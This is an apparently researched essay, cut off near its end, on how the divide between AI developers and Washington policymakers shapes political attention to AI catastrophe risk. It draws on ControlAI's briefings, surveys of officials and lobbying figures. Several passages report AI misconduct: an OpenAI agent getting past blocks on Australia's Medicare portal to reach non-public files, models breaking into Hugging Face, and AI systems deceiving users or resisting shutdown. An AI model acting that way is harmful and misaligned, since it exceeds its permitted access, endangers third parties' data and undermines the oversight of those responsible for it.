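# The separation between AI developers and policymakers, and how it affects attention to AI risk

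## Two communities and the routes between them

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, these companies are concentrated in and around San Francisco, about 2,400 miles west of the federal government in Washington, D.C. Policymakers are elected officials, senior appointees and the staff who help them shape law or government action. Most of them trained in different fields from the people at these companies, know different people and expect different things of AI. Researchers and commentators disagree about how this separation affects politics.

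They argue about it mainly because of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or, at the extreme, human extinction. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column in September 2026, most people see AI as a modestly useful, smarter search engine, while many of those who build it worry that it could badly damage or destroy humanity. The worry usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

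### Miles and hours

OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased roughly a million square feet of San Francisco office space in two years, as Hong reported in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (2026). Google is the city's largest office tenant, OpenAI the second and Anthropic the fourth. The neighborhoods of SoMa and Mission Bay account for a quarter of active demand for AI offices in the country, according to The Next Web's *AI now wants half of America's tech office space*. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London.

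The average nonstop flight from San Francisco to Washington takes 5 hours and 24 minutes, according to FlightConnections' *Direct flights from San Francisco to Washington* (2026), and airlines fly 18 a week to Reagan National, the airport nearest the Capitol. A 1966 federal rule generally limits nonstop flights there to 1,250 miles, so the San Francisco route needs an exemption. United made the first such flight from San Francisco in May 2012. According to the San Francisco airport (SFO, 2012), it left at 1 p.m. and was due at 9:17 p.m. local time, and the return flight left at 8 the next morning. On that schedule, a traveler needed parts of three days to attend one meeting in Washington. The three-hour time difference is a smaller but daily nuisance, since two offices that both work nine to five overlap for only five hours.

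Miles, travel time and time zones separate the two communities, but AI companies can spend money to reduce this distance. In 2025, OpenAI planned its first Washington office, where policymakers could get training on its tools and sometimes see early previews (Albergotti, *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, 2025). Anthropic, which had outgrown a coworking space, announced a permanent office and a tripled policy team (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, 2026). The labs remain in California, so a policymaker who visits one of these offices is more likely to meet a policy specialist than someone who trains models.

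### Two cultures

Two groups are socially distant when they have few acquaintances, career paths, habits and terms in common, even if their members work on the same street. The political scientist Amy Zegart called the social distance between Washington and Silicon Valley the "suit-hoodie divide." In *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, she traced it to different views of government's role, how change happens and what makes a career meaningful, though she conceded that culture is hard to measure.

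Some of the separation can be measured. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), 47% of senators and 31% of representatives have law degrees and have practiced law. Congress's roughly 540 members included ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and five former software executives. Seventy percent of representatives and 82% of senators had previously held elected office. AI researchers follow a different career path, and their pay is different too. Hong cites an estimate that current and former OpenAI employees could hold about $135 billion in equity after tax if the company reached its expected valuation.

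The phrase "two cultures" comes from C. P. Snow, who used it for the sciences and the humanities. Schneier (2019), in *We Must Bridge the Gap Between Technology and Policymaking*, applied it to technologists and policymakers. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) describes the divide over AI as one between Washington, where people discuss regulatory scope, legislation and litigation, and San Francisco, where they discuss safety, risk and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). The San Francisco vocabulary includes "x-risk," for existential risk, and "p(doom)," a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Most of the people Rinehart met also had a specific date in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

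Rinehart thought it was "even more true" that technologists do not understand politics than that politicians do not understand technology. In about a dozen conversations with people worried about AI, Rinehart found only one person who knew that regulating AI might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, and that person had learned it from Rinehart's own writing. Searches of two forums where the AI safety community debates policy turned up none of the key court cases on whether government could order a pause in AI development. This is thin evidence about engineers in general, because Rinehart was describing a loose circle of advocates and is a skeptic of the laws they wanted. Many of those advocates were tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Still, lawyers will see a proposal that ignores the courts as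 unserious, whatever its technical merits.

By 2026 the large AI companies had plenty of people who knew Washington. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, published that April, noted that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was a longtime political operative and that Anthropic's, Sarah Heck, had worked at the White House. According to the article, the chief executives still didn't understand how seldom Congress finishes anything on technology. OpenAI had just proposed tax reform and a four-day workweek to a legislature that had stalled on privacy and social media. Nand Mulchandani, a former technology chief at the CIA, told Axios: "Both coasts think that they're in charge." The article ended with the more cynical possibility that companies can propose sweeping ideas they know will fail and later claim to have warned Washington.

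The two places also work at different paces. The San Francisco writer Jasmine Sun spent a week in Washington in early 2026 and wrote about it in *my week with the AI populists* on jasmi.news. Friends at the labs had told Sun there was no time to deal with policy. In Washington, Sun learned that Senator Josh Hawley, who was pursuing aggressive AI regulation, had not tried ChatGPT until December. But Sun also thought the cities were more alike than they first appear, because a single industry dominates each and both draw young, transient, very serious people. Sun called Washington arguably the most "AGI-pilled" city after San Francisco, meaning that people there take AGI seriously, though they start from the damage it might do.

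### How a warning travels

Suppose someone at a frontier developer concludes that a new model is dangerous. The warning can reach a policymaker in at least eight ways.

- Direct meetings. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its then head of policy, Jack Clark, arranged to see congressional leaders and committee heads. Clark told Axios, in *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025), that exponential change was "the hardest concept to communicate."
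- Aides, who read and filter for their bosses. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, hears from aides whose only instruction is that the boss "wants to do something on AI," as Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reported in 2026.
- Fellows and advisers, such as the technologists whom the TechCongress program places in members' offices.
- Lobbyists. Anthropic's met officials in both chambers, the White House and two departments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).
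- Think tanks, which hold briefings and dinners and take policymakers to San Francisco to hear from the companies.
- News coverage, which can be very quick: one researcher's resignation in September 2026 had members of Congress calling for regulation within about 36 hours.
- Constituents. Lehane's view is that politicians say they lead but mostly follow the voters.
- Formal reports from bodies such as the Government Accountability Office. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s.

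Most of these routes depend on access, the ability to get a meeting with a policymaker or senior aide and be listened to. News and constituents can reach policymakers without it.

By early May 2026, previews of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had raised concern about how fast someone might exploit flaws in software. Warnings like this start inside a company, because developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. A warning can go unheard if the people who understand it are too busy to tell policymakers. It can also reach a congressional aide who, without good nonpartisan expertise to draw on, has trouble telling a real jump in capability from a product launch. In a 2016 survey that Kornberg and Kinsella cite in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), 81% of senior congressional staff called access to such expertise very important, but only 24%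 were very satisfied with what they had.

Policymakers may also disbelieve the warnings they hear. A company that warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to build AI faster sounds to many listeners like a hypocrite or a marketer, and their own experience of AI may be a tool that drafts emails. Even a warning that policymakers believe can still get less attention than other issues. In Washington, Sun heard most about data centers and the safety of children who talk to chatbots, both of which have visible victims and angry voters.

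The Mythos warning reached policymakers, at least in part. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the administration was reportedly considering a rule requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the federal review of new drugs. It probably helped that the model already existed and that officials were familiar with the danger it posed, which was hacking.

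### Attention, belief and action

Political attention is the time and priority that policymakers give an issue, as seen in hearings, statements, bills and staff work. It is different from agreement or action. One senator may hold a hearing on AI catastrophe to ridicule the idea, while another may privately fear it and never find time for it. Attention may also fail to produce law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, after more than half of voters in a midterm exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

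Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills that state legislators had introduced across 48 states in 2026. That is a great deal of attention to AI, but readers can infer very little from the count about how much of it went to catastrophic risk.

### How issues reach the agenda

Political scientists have two well-known theories of why governments take up some problems and not others. John Kingdon published his in 1984. He described three largely independent streams: problems that compete for attention, policy proposals that specialists develop, and politics, including the national mood and who holds power. An issue gets onto the agenda when the three meet during a brief "policy window." This often happens because a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and energy in a cause, ties a favored proposal to a problem that people are suddenly worried about.

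Timing matters a great deal in this theory. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to move to the next problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand. Most policy windows close before anyone has used them. In Kingdon's terms, the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that two members of the House released in June 2026, is a proposal whose window has not yet opened. A developer who brings Washington a frightening problem but no workable proposal has supplied only the problem stream, one of the three that Kingdon describes.

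The theory's weakness is that one can easily look back at any law and find three streams that met. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the complaint that scholars who apply the theory use the same terms without agreeing on their definitions.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued in *The Politics of Attention* that policymakers rarely lack information. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks and academics bombard them with it, and the hard part is sorting out what matters. The book defines a signal as any detectable change in the world, whether or not anyone attends to it. Governments do not respond in proportion to a signal's strength. They ignore some signals for years, partly because people can attend to only a few things at once and partly because American institutions make any decision difficult. Then they react abruptly, at times on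 poor evidence. Jones and Baumgartner's example of overreaction is the invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction.

How strong a warning must be to prompt action also varies. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year can fail in a year crowded with other issues, and an organized campaign can make a weak warning succeed. Sometimes the way people see an issue changes more than the facts do. Americans in the 1950s associated nuclear power with progress, but by the 1960s many associated it with danger. The pattern of long calm broken by sudden bursts of attention also appears outside the United States. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, tested explanations for it on Belgian parliamentary questions and news coverage from the 1990s, and found that institutional friction and cascades of attention each contributed.

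Neither theory is about geography, so both complicate the claim that distance is to blame. If Jones and Baumgartner are right, policymakers already have more information than they can handle, and another briefing from San Francisco would add to it. Being closer would help only if it changed which information they select and trust. If Kingdon is right, policymakers won't act on even a trusted warning until they also have a proposal and a political motive.

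### Four views of the separation

People who have thought about the gap between developers and Washington come down in roughly four places.

- Distance hides the risk: policymakers seldom meet the people who see AI advancing up close, and so they give the danger less attention than it deserves.
- Developers and their donors are already too close to government, and the thing to fear is capture, in which policy serves an interested group because that group supplies the people, money or information policymakers rely on.
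- Alarm about AI is a local belief of the Bay Area, which spreads among friends and colleagues there, and distance lets Washington judge it with a cooler head.
- Politics decides, through voters, money, party and committee turf, and better information about the risk would change little without them.

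## The view that distance hides the risk from Washington, and what policymakers know

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is probably still the best-known case for the idea that policymakers in Washington can't see what AI developers in San Francisco see. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI labs, and called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He also predicted that the US government would come to recognize what was happening, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. On this account, policymakers eventually find out, but late, when they have fewer choices left.

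Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, made a similar case in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, telling technologists that the gap between Silicon Valley's and Washington's understanding of AI was perhaps the greatest strategic threat to good decisions about it. Beall thought the country might have 1,000 days. Beall asked engineers to take government jobs with real authority and the labs to be far more open with officials.

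Beall's explanation of the gap doesn't fit easily with the view that distance hides the risk. Until recently, Beall said, many people who worried about AGI thought it dangerous to raise the subject in Washington. They called it an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm by spreading, because talking about AGI there might speed up what they feared. Beall blamed their deliberate silence for the number of people in Washington who hadn't heard of AGI or discounted it. Beall also compared the situation to the September 11 attacks, when, in Beall's telling, the government had enough data and expertise but lacked imagination. If the comparison is a good one, Washington may not be short of information.

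ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, says most decision-makers and most of the public don't know that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, called this the "awareness gap" and argued that it has to be closed before any serious policy is possible, because no country will make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence without understanding why it should.

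Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers work with new models before anyone else does, so they see new abilities and new failures first.
2. Using a strong model every day teaches people things that a written report doesn't.
3. People believe warnings from those they know, and few policymakers know anyone who trains models.
4. Officials therefore learn about the danger late, and give it less attention than they would if they had seen the same evidence.

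### How the steps hold up

The developers' head start over policymakers shrank in 2026. Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public, helped push the White House toward vetting the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each received the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely. Still, an official who looks at a finished model shortly before its release knows much less about it than the people who trained it. The official has missed months of earlier versions and will hear about anything odd in internal tests only if the company mentions it.

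The point about daily use is plausible. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), who briefs British legislators for ControlAI, recalled a parliamentary aide who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" and found that view fairly common. Many people in these meetings had tried a chatbot a few times and been unimpressed. Those who had asked for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but even they didn't conclude that something enormous was coming.

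ControlAI's history partly supports the claim about trust. The group began with no contacts in Parliament, and García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, described the first ten or so supporters as the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. This is how a warning should spread if people believe those they know. But the early supporters came from cold emails, so personal connections seem to have sped up the spread without being needed to start it.

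The Trump administration probably did learn about the risk late. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* put its change of mind about a year after Vice President JD Vance's speech on AI in Paris, and described a growing number of agencies and officials who shared fears that the White House adviser David Sacks had once dismissed. The commentary connects the change to models that had become more capable and more dangerous. If that's right, officials learned from the technology itself, at about the time it could do something that frightened them, and didn't need to be closer to San Francisco to learn it.

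### What legislators know

This view assumes that policymakers don't already know about the risk. The most cited figure on this comes from García Martínez, who briefed more than 70 members of British legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% were "only somewhat familiar" with AI, meaning they occasionally used something like ChatGPT for a basic task. Their staff knew slightly more about AI.

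This estimate is one adviser's impression from many meetings, and García Martínez describes no questionnaire or scoring behind it. García Martínez is also an advocate whose job depends on a gap in policymakers' knowledge. The people who accepted a briefing may differ from those who ignored the email, and it is unclear whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. García Martínez first approached legislators interested in AI, which would make the group better informed than average. But people who already knew the subject well had less reason to attend a 45-minute introduction. The estimate is believable as a rough picture, though too weak to support a precise claim.

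García Martínez attributes the legislators' ignorance to a lack of staff time, which has little to do with distance. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Nobody in such an office has the time to follow AI. More than two-thirds of the legislators in these meetings sat at Westminster, in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters, yet most had evidently learned little from having a frontier developer nearby. Several also said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, a different message from the statement about extinction that the industry's leaders had signed.

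By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators in person and 14 to staff alone. Members of the Commons made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. García Martínez wrote that many of them were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists a shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. Someone who doesn't know this basic fact about how developers make these systems will find most warnings about loss of control hard to follow.

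There are similar stories about Congress. In February 2025, an advocate whom García Martínez quotes met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply read a language model's inner workings. Two months later, the director of a district office asked the same advocate for material to help explain what a data center is. The advocate was arguing that the field should spend more on advocacy, so probably didn't choose the best-informed offices as examples.

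In January 2026, one researcher made a more systematic attempt to cover Congress, spending a few hundred dollars to have Anthropic's Claude search the web for public statements on AI by every sitting member. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity's existence, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. GPT-4o rated roughly 20 members, or about 4% of Congress, as taking AGI seriously. For 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude found nothing substantial on AI.

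The members who took AGI seriously came from both parties, although most of those who feared most for humanity were Democrats. Three of the most safety-minded had technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. None of the three represents the Bay Area, and they seem to have come to the subject through study. This is weak evidence, from only three people, that social distance matters more than geographic distance.

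About a third of the members who took AGI seriously spoke of it mainly as a race that the United States must not lose to China, and saw it as a reason to go faster. This fits poorly with ControlAI's version of the view, which assumes that awareness of what AI might become will lead to concern about the danger.

The scores are noisy, as the researcher admitted. A larger problem is that public statements are a weak guide to what politicians believe. Members talk about what their voters and party leaders want to hear about, and some repeat a line about existential risk that an aide wrote for them. A member with no recorded statement could be ignorant, indifferent or discreet, and the scores don't show which. The snapshot is also old for this subject, since it predates Mythos and all the incidents of the summer.

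Other observers also have to infer policymakers' beliefs from public signals. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, said in September 2026 that the signals from political leaders did not represent "an understanding of the crisis." The day before that article appeared, President Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy," so he had at least heard of them. People who say that Washington doesn't understand AI risk often fail to distinguish policymakers who have never heard the argument from those who have heard it and think it's wrong or inconvenient.

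Some members of Congress have clearly encountered the idea that AI could threaten human survival. At a House roundtable, according to the Office of Rep. Min, someone asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us. Beall, another panelist, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. A member who arrived wondering about extinction could reasonably have left thinking that the experts disagreed about it and that China was the urgent problem.

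### What it means that half of them signed

ControlAI asks each legislator it briefs to support a public statement. García Martínez reported that one in three had done so by May 2025, and Andrea put the figure at about one in two by March 2026. If a single meeting can persuade half the legislators briefed to declare publicly that superintelligence is a threat, then lack of information looks like a large part of the problem. That inference depends on how ControlAI arrived at the figure.

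A later assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives the exact rate as 48.5%. It excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without a meeting. Both choices are reasonable. The writers belong to a volunteer community founded by some of ControlAI's staff, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Much of their data came from ControlAI itself, and no outsider appears to have redone the count.

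By May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. If each of 160 meetings had briefed one new person, a signing rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. The rest must have come some other way, perhaps by email or on a colleague's recommendation. The assessment attributes five to ten to constituents' emails. A fair number of legislators therefore seem to have signed without a briefing, and some of those who were briefed might have signed anyway. Nobody can say how many without a comparison group. Randomized experiments on informing legislators, which do have comparison groups, are discussed later under the view that politics decides.

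Who agreed to a meeting also matters. The 125 signatories are about 8.9% of all the country's parliamentarians, and support in British legislatures would stay at that level if everyone ControlAI hasn't yet persuaded refused. If those who never replied would respond like those who did, support could reach about half. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and the conversion rate doesn't narrow it down because it excludes parliamentarians who didn't answer ControlAI's emails.

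The rise from a third to a half is ambiguous too. ControlAI may have become better at explaining the risk. But legislators who met the group in 2026 could see dozens of colleagues' names on the list, had read another year of news about AI, and in some cases had been introduced by a friend. García Martínez thinks early supporters took a bigger personal risk than later ones, and this alone could account for much of the increase.

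The statement opens by accurately reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialized AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security." It ends by asking the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. The statement gives no probability or date, so a legislator could sign it while thinking that superintelligence is a century away. A legislator could also sign it out of a general wish to see technology companies regulated.

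Even so, the signatures are evidence that most legislators had not already weighed the argument and rejected it. If they had, 45 minutes with a stranger would not have moved so many of them. Before the campaign started, aides and members told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction," but more than a hundred people did. Some signatories did more than sign, which suggests that the signature meant something to them. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, members from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, although the Commons had not considered it as of early May.

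Many British legislators probably had no settled view on AI catastrophe and were willing to take one when asked. This supports the claim that awareness was low, but it is much weaker evidence that low awareness was the obstacle, because legislators with no settled view might have signed a statement about the benefits of AI just as readily.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to Washington. Over about nine months, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 congressional offices, with the equivalent of a little more than one full-time staff member, according to lgonza. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members and staff since mid-2025. These are counts of meetings, and a meeting with an aide falls far short of a public commitment from a member.

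### What officials who work on AI believe

Asking everyone the same questions gives better evidence than an advocate's recollections, but few such surveys exist. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Many officials said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which is more convincing because they were describing their own ignorance. They worried about surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and their support for regulation grew between the two surveys. But these were town and county officials, surveyed before AI agents were in wide use, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

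The most informative recent survey is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It covered 111 people between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department, a third in the White House and its offices, and 17% in or for Congress.

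Their expectations sound more like San Francisco than like the Washington that Beall described:

- The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains around 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035.
- The median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never come.
- Asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, the median respondent said 33%, and 87% said at least 10%.
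- About a quarter saw a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The respondents feared mass death less than might be expected of someone who gives AI a one-in-three chance of slipping out of human control, probably because they understood loss of control in a milder sense. In another question, 39% named people's gradual surrender of decisions to AI among the top three threats to national security, and this can go far in a country without causing any deaths. Opinion also varied widely. The middle half of the answers on loss of control ran from 15% to 75%, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

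Of the 56 respondents who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest level society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The survey closed six days before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the incident could not have influenced the answers.

This sample does not represent Washington as a whole. The institute recruited through its own professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have reached too many people who think AI is important.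 Of the 350 people invited, 239 did not complete the survey. Even if all 239 had considered loss of control unlikely, roughly a quarter of the officials and former officials invited would still have put its probability at 10% or more, which counts against the view that Washington is unaware of the risk.

When asked what the national security community gets wrong about AI, though, the respondents mostly described that community much as Beall had. Almost all agreed that it underestimates how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that it "does not yet feel the AGI." Specialists usually think their colleagues neglect their subject, and these colleagues had no chance to reply, but the complaint fits what ControlAI found among legislators. A Pentagon official may well share an engineer's timeline while a member of Congress who works a couple of miles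 away and votes on the Pentagon's budget has never spoken publicly about AI.

Familiarity with AI did not make everyone afraid of it, either. Most respondents used AI tools at least several times a week. Some of them considered current systems too unreliable for security work, and one thought the country was "vastly overestimating the gains" from AI while underestimating its risks. Others said AGI was not a useful idea for policymaking. This is a problem for the second step of the argument, because people who use AI regularly evidently draw different conclusions about it. Whether the alarmed insiders are right is a separate question, discussed under the view that alarm is a local belief.

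The respondents also said they knew of no threshold, framework or process for deciding how to respond to a sign of losing control. Better awareness would not fix this, because an early warning is of limited use to an official who has no procedure for acting on it.

### Distance or silence

Sometimes officials don't know about a danger because a company that knows about it hasn't told them. From the outside, this looks the same as ignorance caused by distance. Two cases from 2026 help distinguish the two.

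On June 18, an OpenAI agent working on an internal test was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reported that the company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the incident.

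OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, so for the first 54 of those 84 days neither the company nor the Australian government seems to have known about it. The government's own systems had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure too. For the remaining 30 days, OpenAI knew but Australia did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quoted the company as saying it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts."

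The message then went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took until September 15 to alert the country's cyber defense authorities.

The distance view explains some of this. The agent ran on an internal model in a private test, so OpenAI could discover what had happened and outsiders mostly could not, which fits the first step of the argument. The mailbox also suggests social distance, since researchers normally use it to report security flaws, and a company with a trusted contact at Australia's cyber agency might have called instead. But geographic distance explains little of the 30-day gap, because an email sent on August 12 would have arrived just as quickly.

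Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Perhaps Altman had not yet heard about it. If so, OpenAI had not told its own chief executive, and closer ties between the company and Canberra would not have helped. Altman later conceded to Albanese that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here," and OpenAI said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

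Anthropic's case is a better test of this view because there was little distance between the company and Washington. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a gathering with Trump in late September. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Amodei did not mention there that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on Thursday, October 8, and published a blog post the following evening. One official said the company was "hiding the ball."

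Anthropic responded that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had completed its reviews. That is a fair reason to wait, up to a point, because a company that reports every anomaly before checking it will raise many false alarms. AI companies also complained to Curi that the administration's process for reporting incidents was not straightforward, and Anthropic was helping a federal task force develop one. The accusation of concealment comes from an unnamed official who was already annoyed with the company, and how much Amodei knew on the day of the gathering isn't public. But the officials left without the information even though the two sides were in the same place and had each other's attention.

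Someone who holds the distance view could reply that companies find it easier to withhold information from people they barely know. That may be true of OpenAI and Australia, but it is harder to argue for Anthropic, which was well established in Washington by then.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is distance, visits, fellowships, Washington offices and briefings like ControlAI's should help. If it is silence, governments would need rules about which incidents a company must report, to whom and how soon, and protection for employees who report them first. Congress has been slow to learn about this part of the problem too. In December 2024, according to the advocate García Martínez quotes, at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

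## The view that AI developers and their donors are already too close to government

People who worry about capture think Washington already has too much contact with AI developers. They point to the industry's many lobbyists, donors and former employees in the city, and they expect more contact to make policy worse. They disagree about who is doing the capturing. Some blame the companies, which want rules that suit their business. Others blame rich donors who fear human extinction and who, on this account, placed their own people in government and drew attention away from the harms AI already does. Both groups blame Anthropic, so their accounts are hard to separate.

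### What the companies spend

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a very small group of corporations, executives and investors stands to make enormous profits from AI, and so spends heavily to decide how government regulates it. Academics, independent experts and ordinary citizens can't match the money, and politicians hear less from them. The center says corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for." Some politicians agree, including Senator Josh Hawley, who told Quartz (2025) that AI companies "come in and they flood the zone with money," repeating what had worked for social media.

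Companies have to disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter, so outsiders can check much of the evidence for this view. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in those three months, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million.

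Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The company figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which doesn't obviously explain a difference that large. Even the lower sum is about 31% above what Issue One found for the same three companies one quarter before, so spending grew on either count. Meta still spent more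 than any other big technology firm, $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These totals overstate lobbying about AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, competition and children's safety online. Counts of AI lobbyists, meanwhile, include many people who don't work for AI companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% a few years before. That figure includes anyone who raised the subject even once during the year. In 2023, the organizations that listed AI in their filings already included Coca-Cola and the professional hockey league.

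OpenAI's Washington office, the Workshop, opened in May 2026 a few blocks from the White House. Campaigners writing for Common Dreams called it a lobbying office. They also complained that Sam Altman was in closed-door meetings at the White House and on Capitol Hill within days of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face that July. They thought he was protecting his company while the White House was settling the details of an order on AI. Someone who thinks distance between developers and policymakers hides AI risk would want Altman in those meetings to explain what had gone wrong.

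### Super PACs on both sides

AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates, and dark money groups are those that don't disclose their donors.

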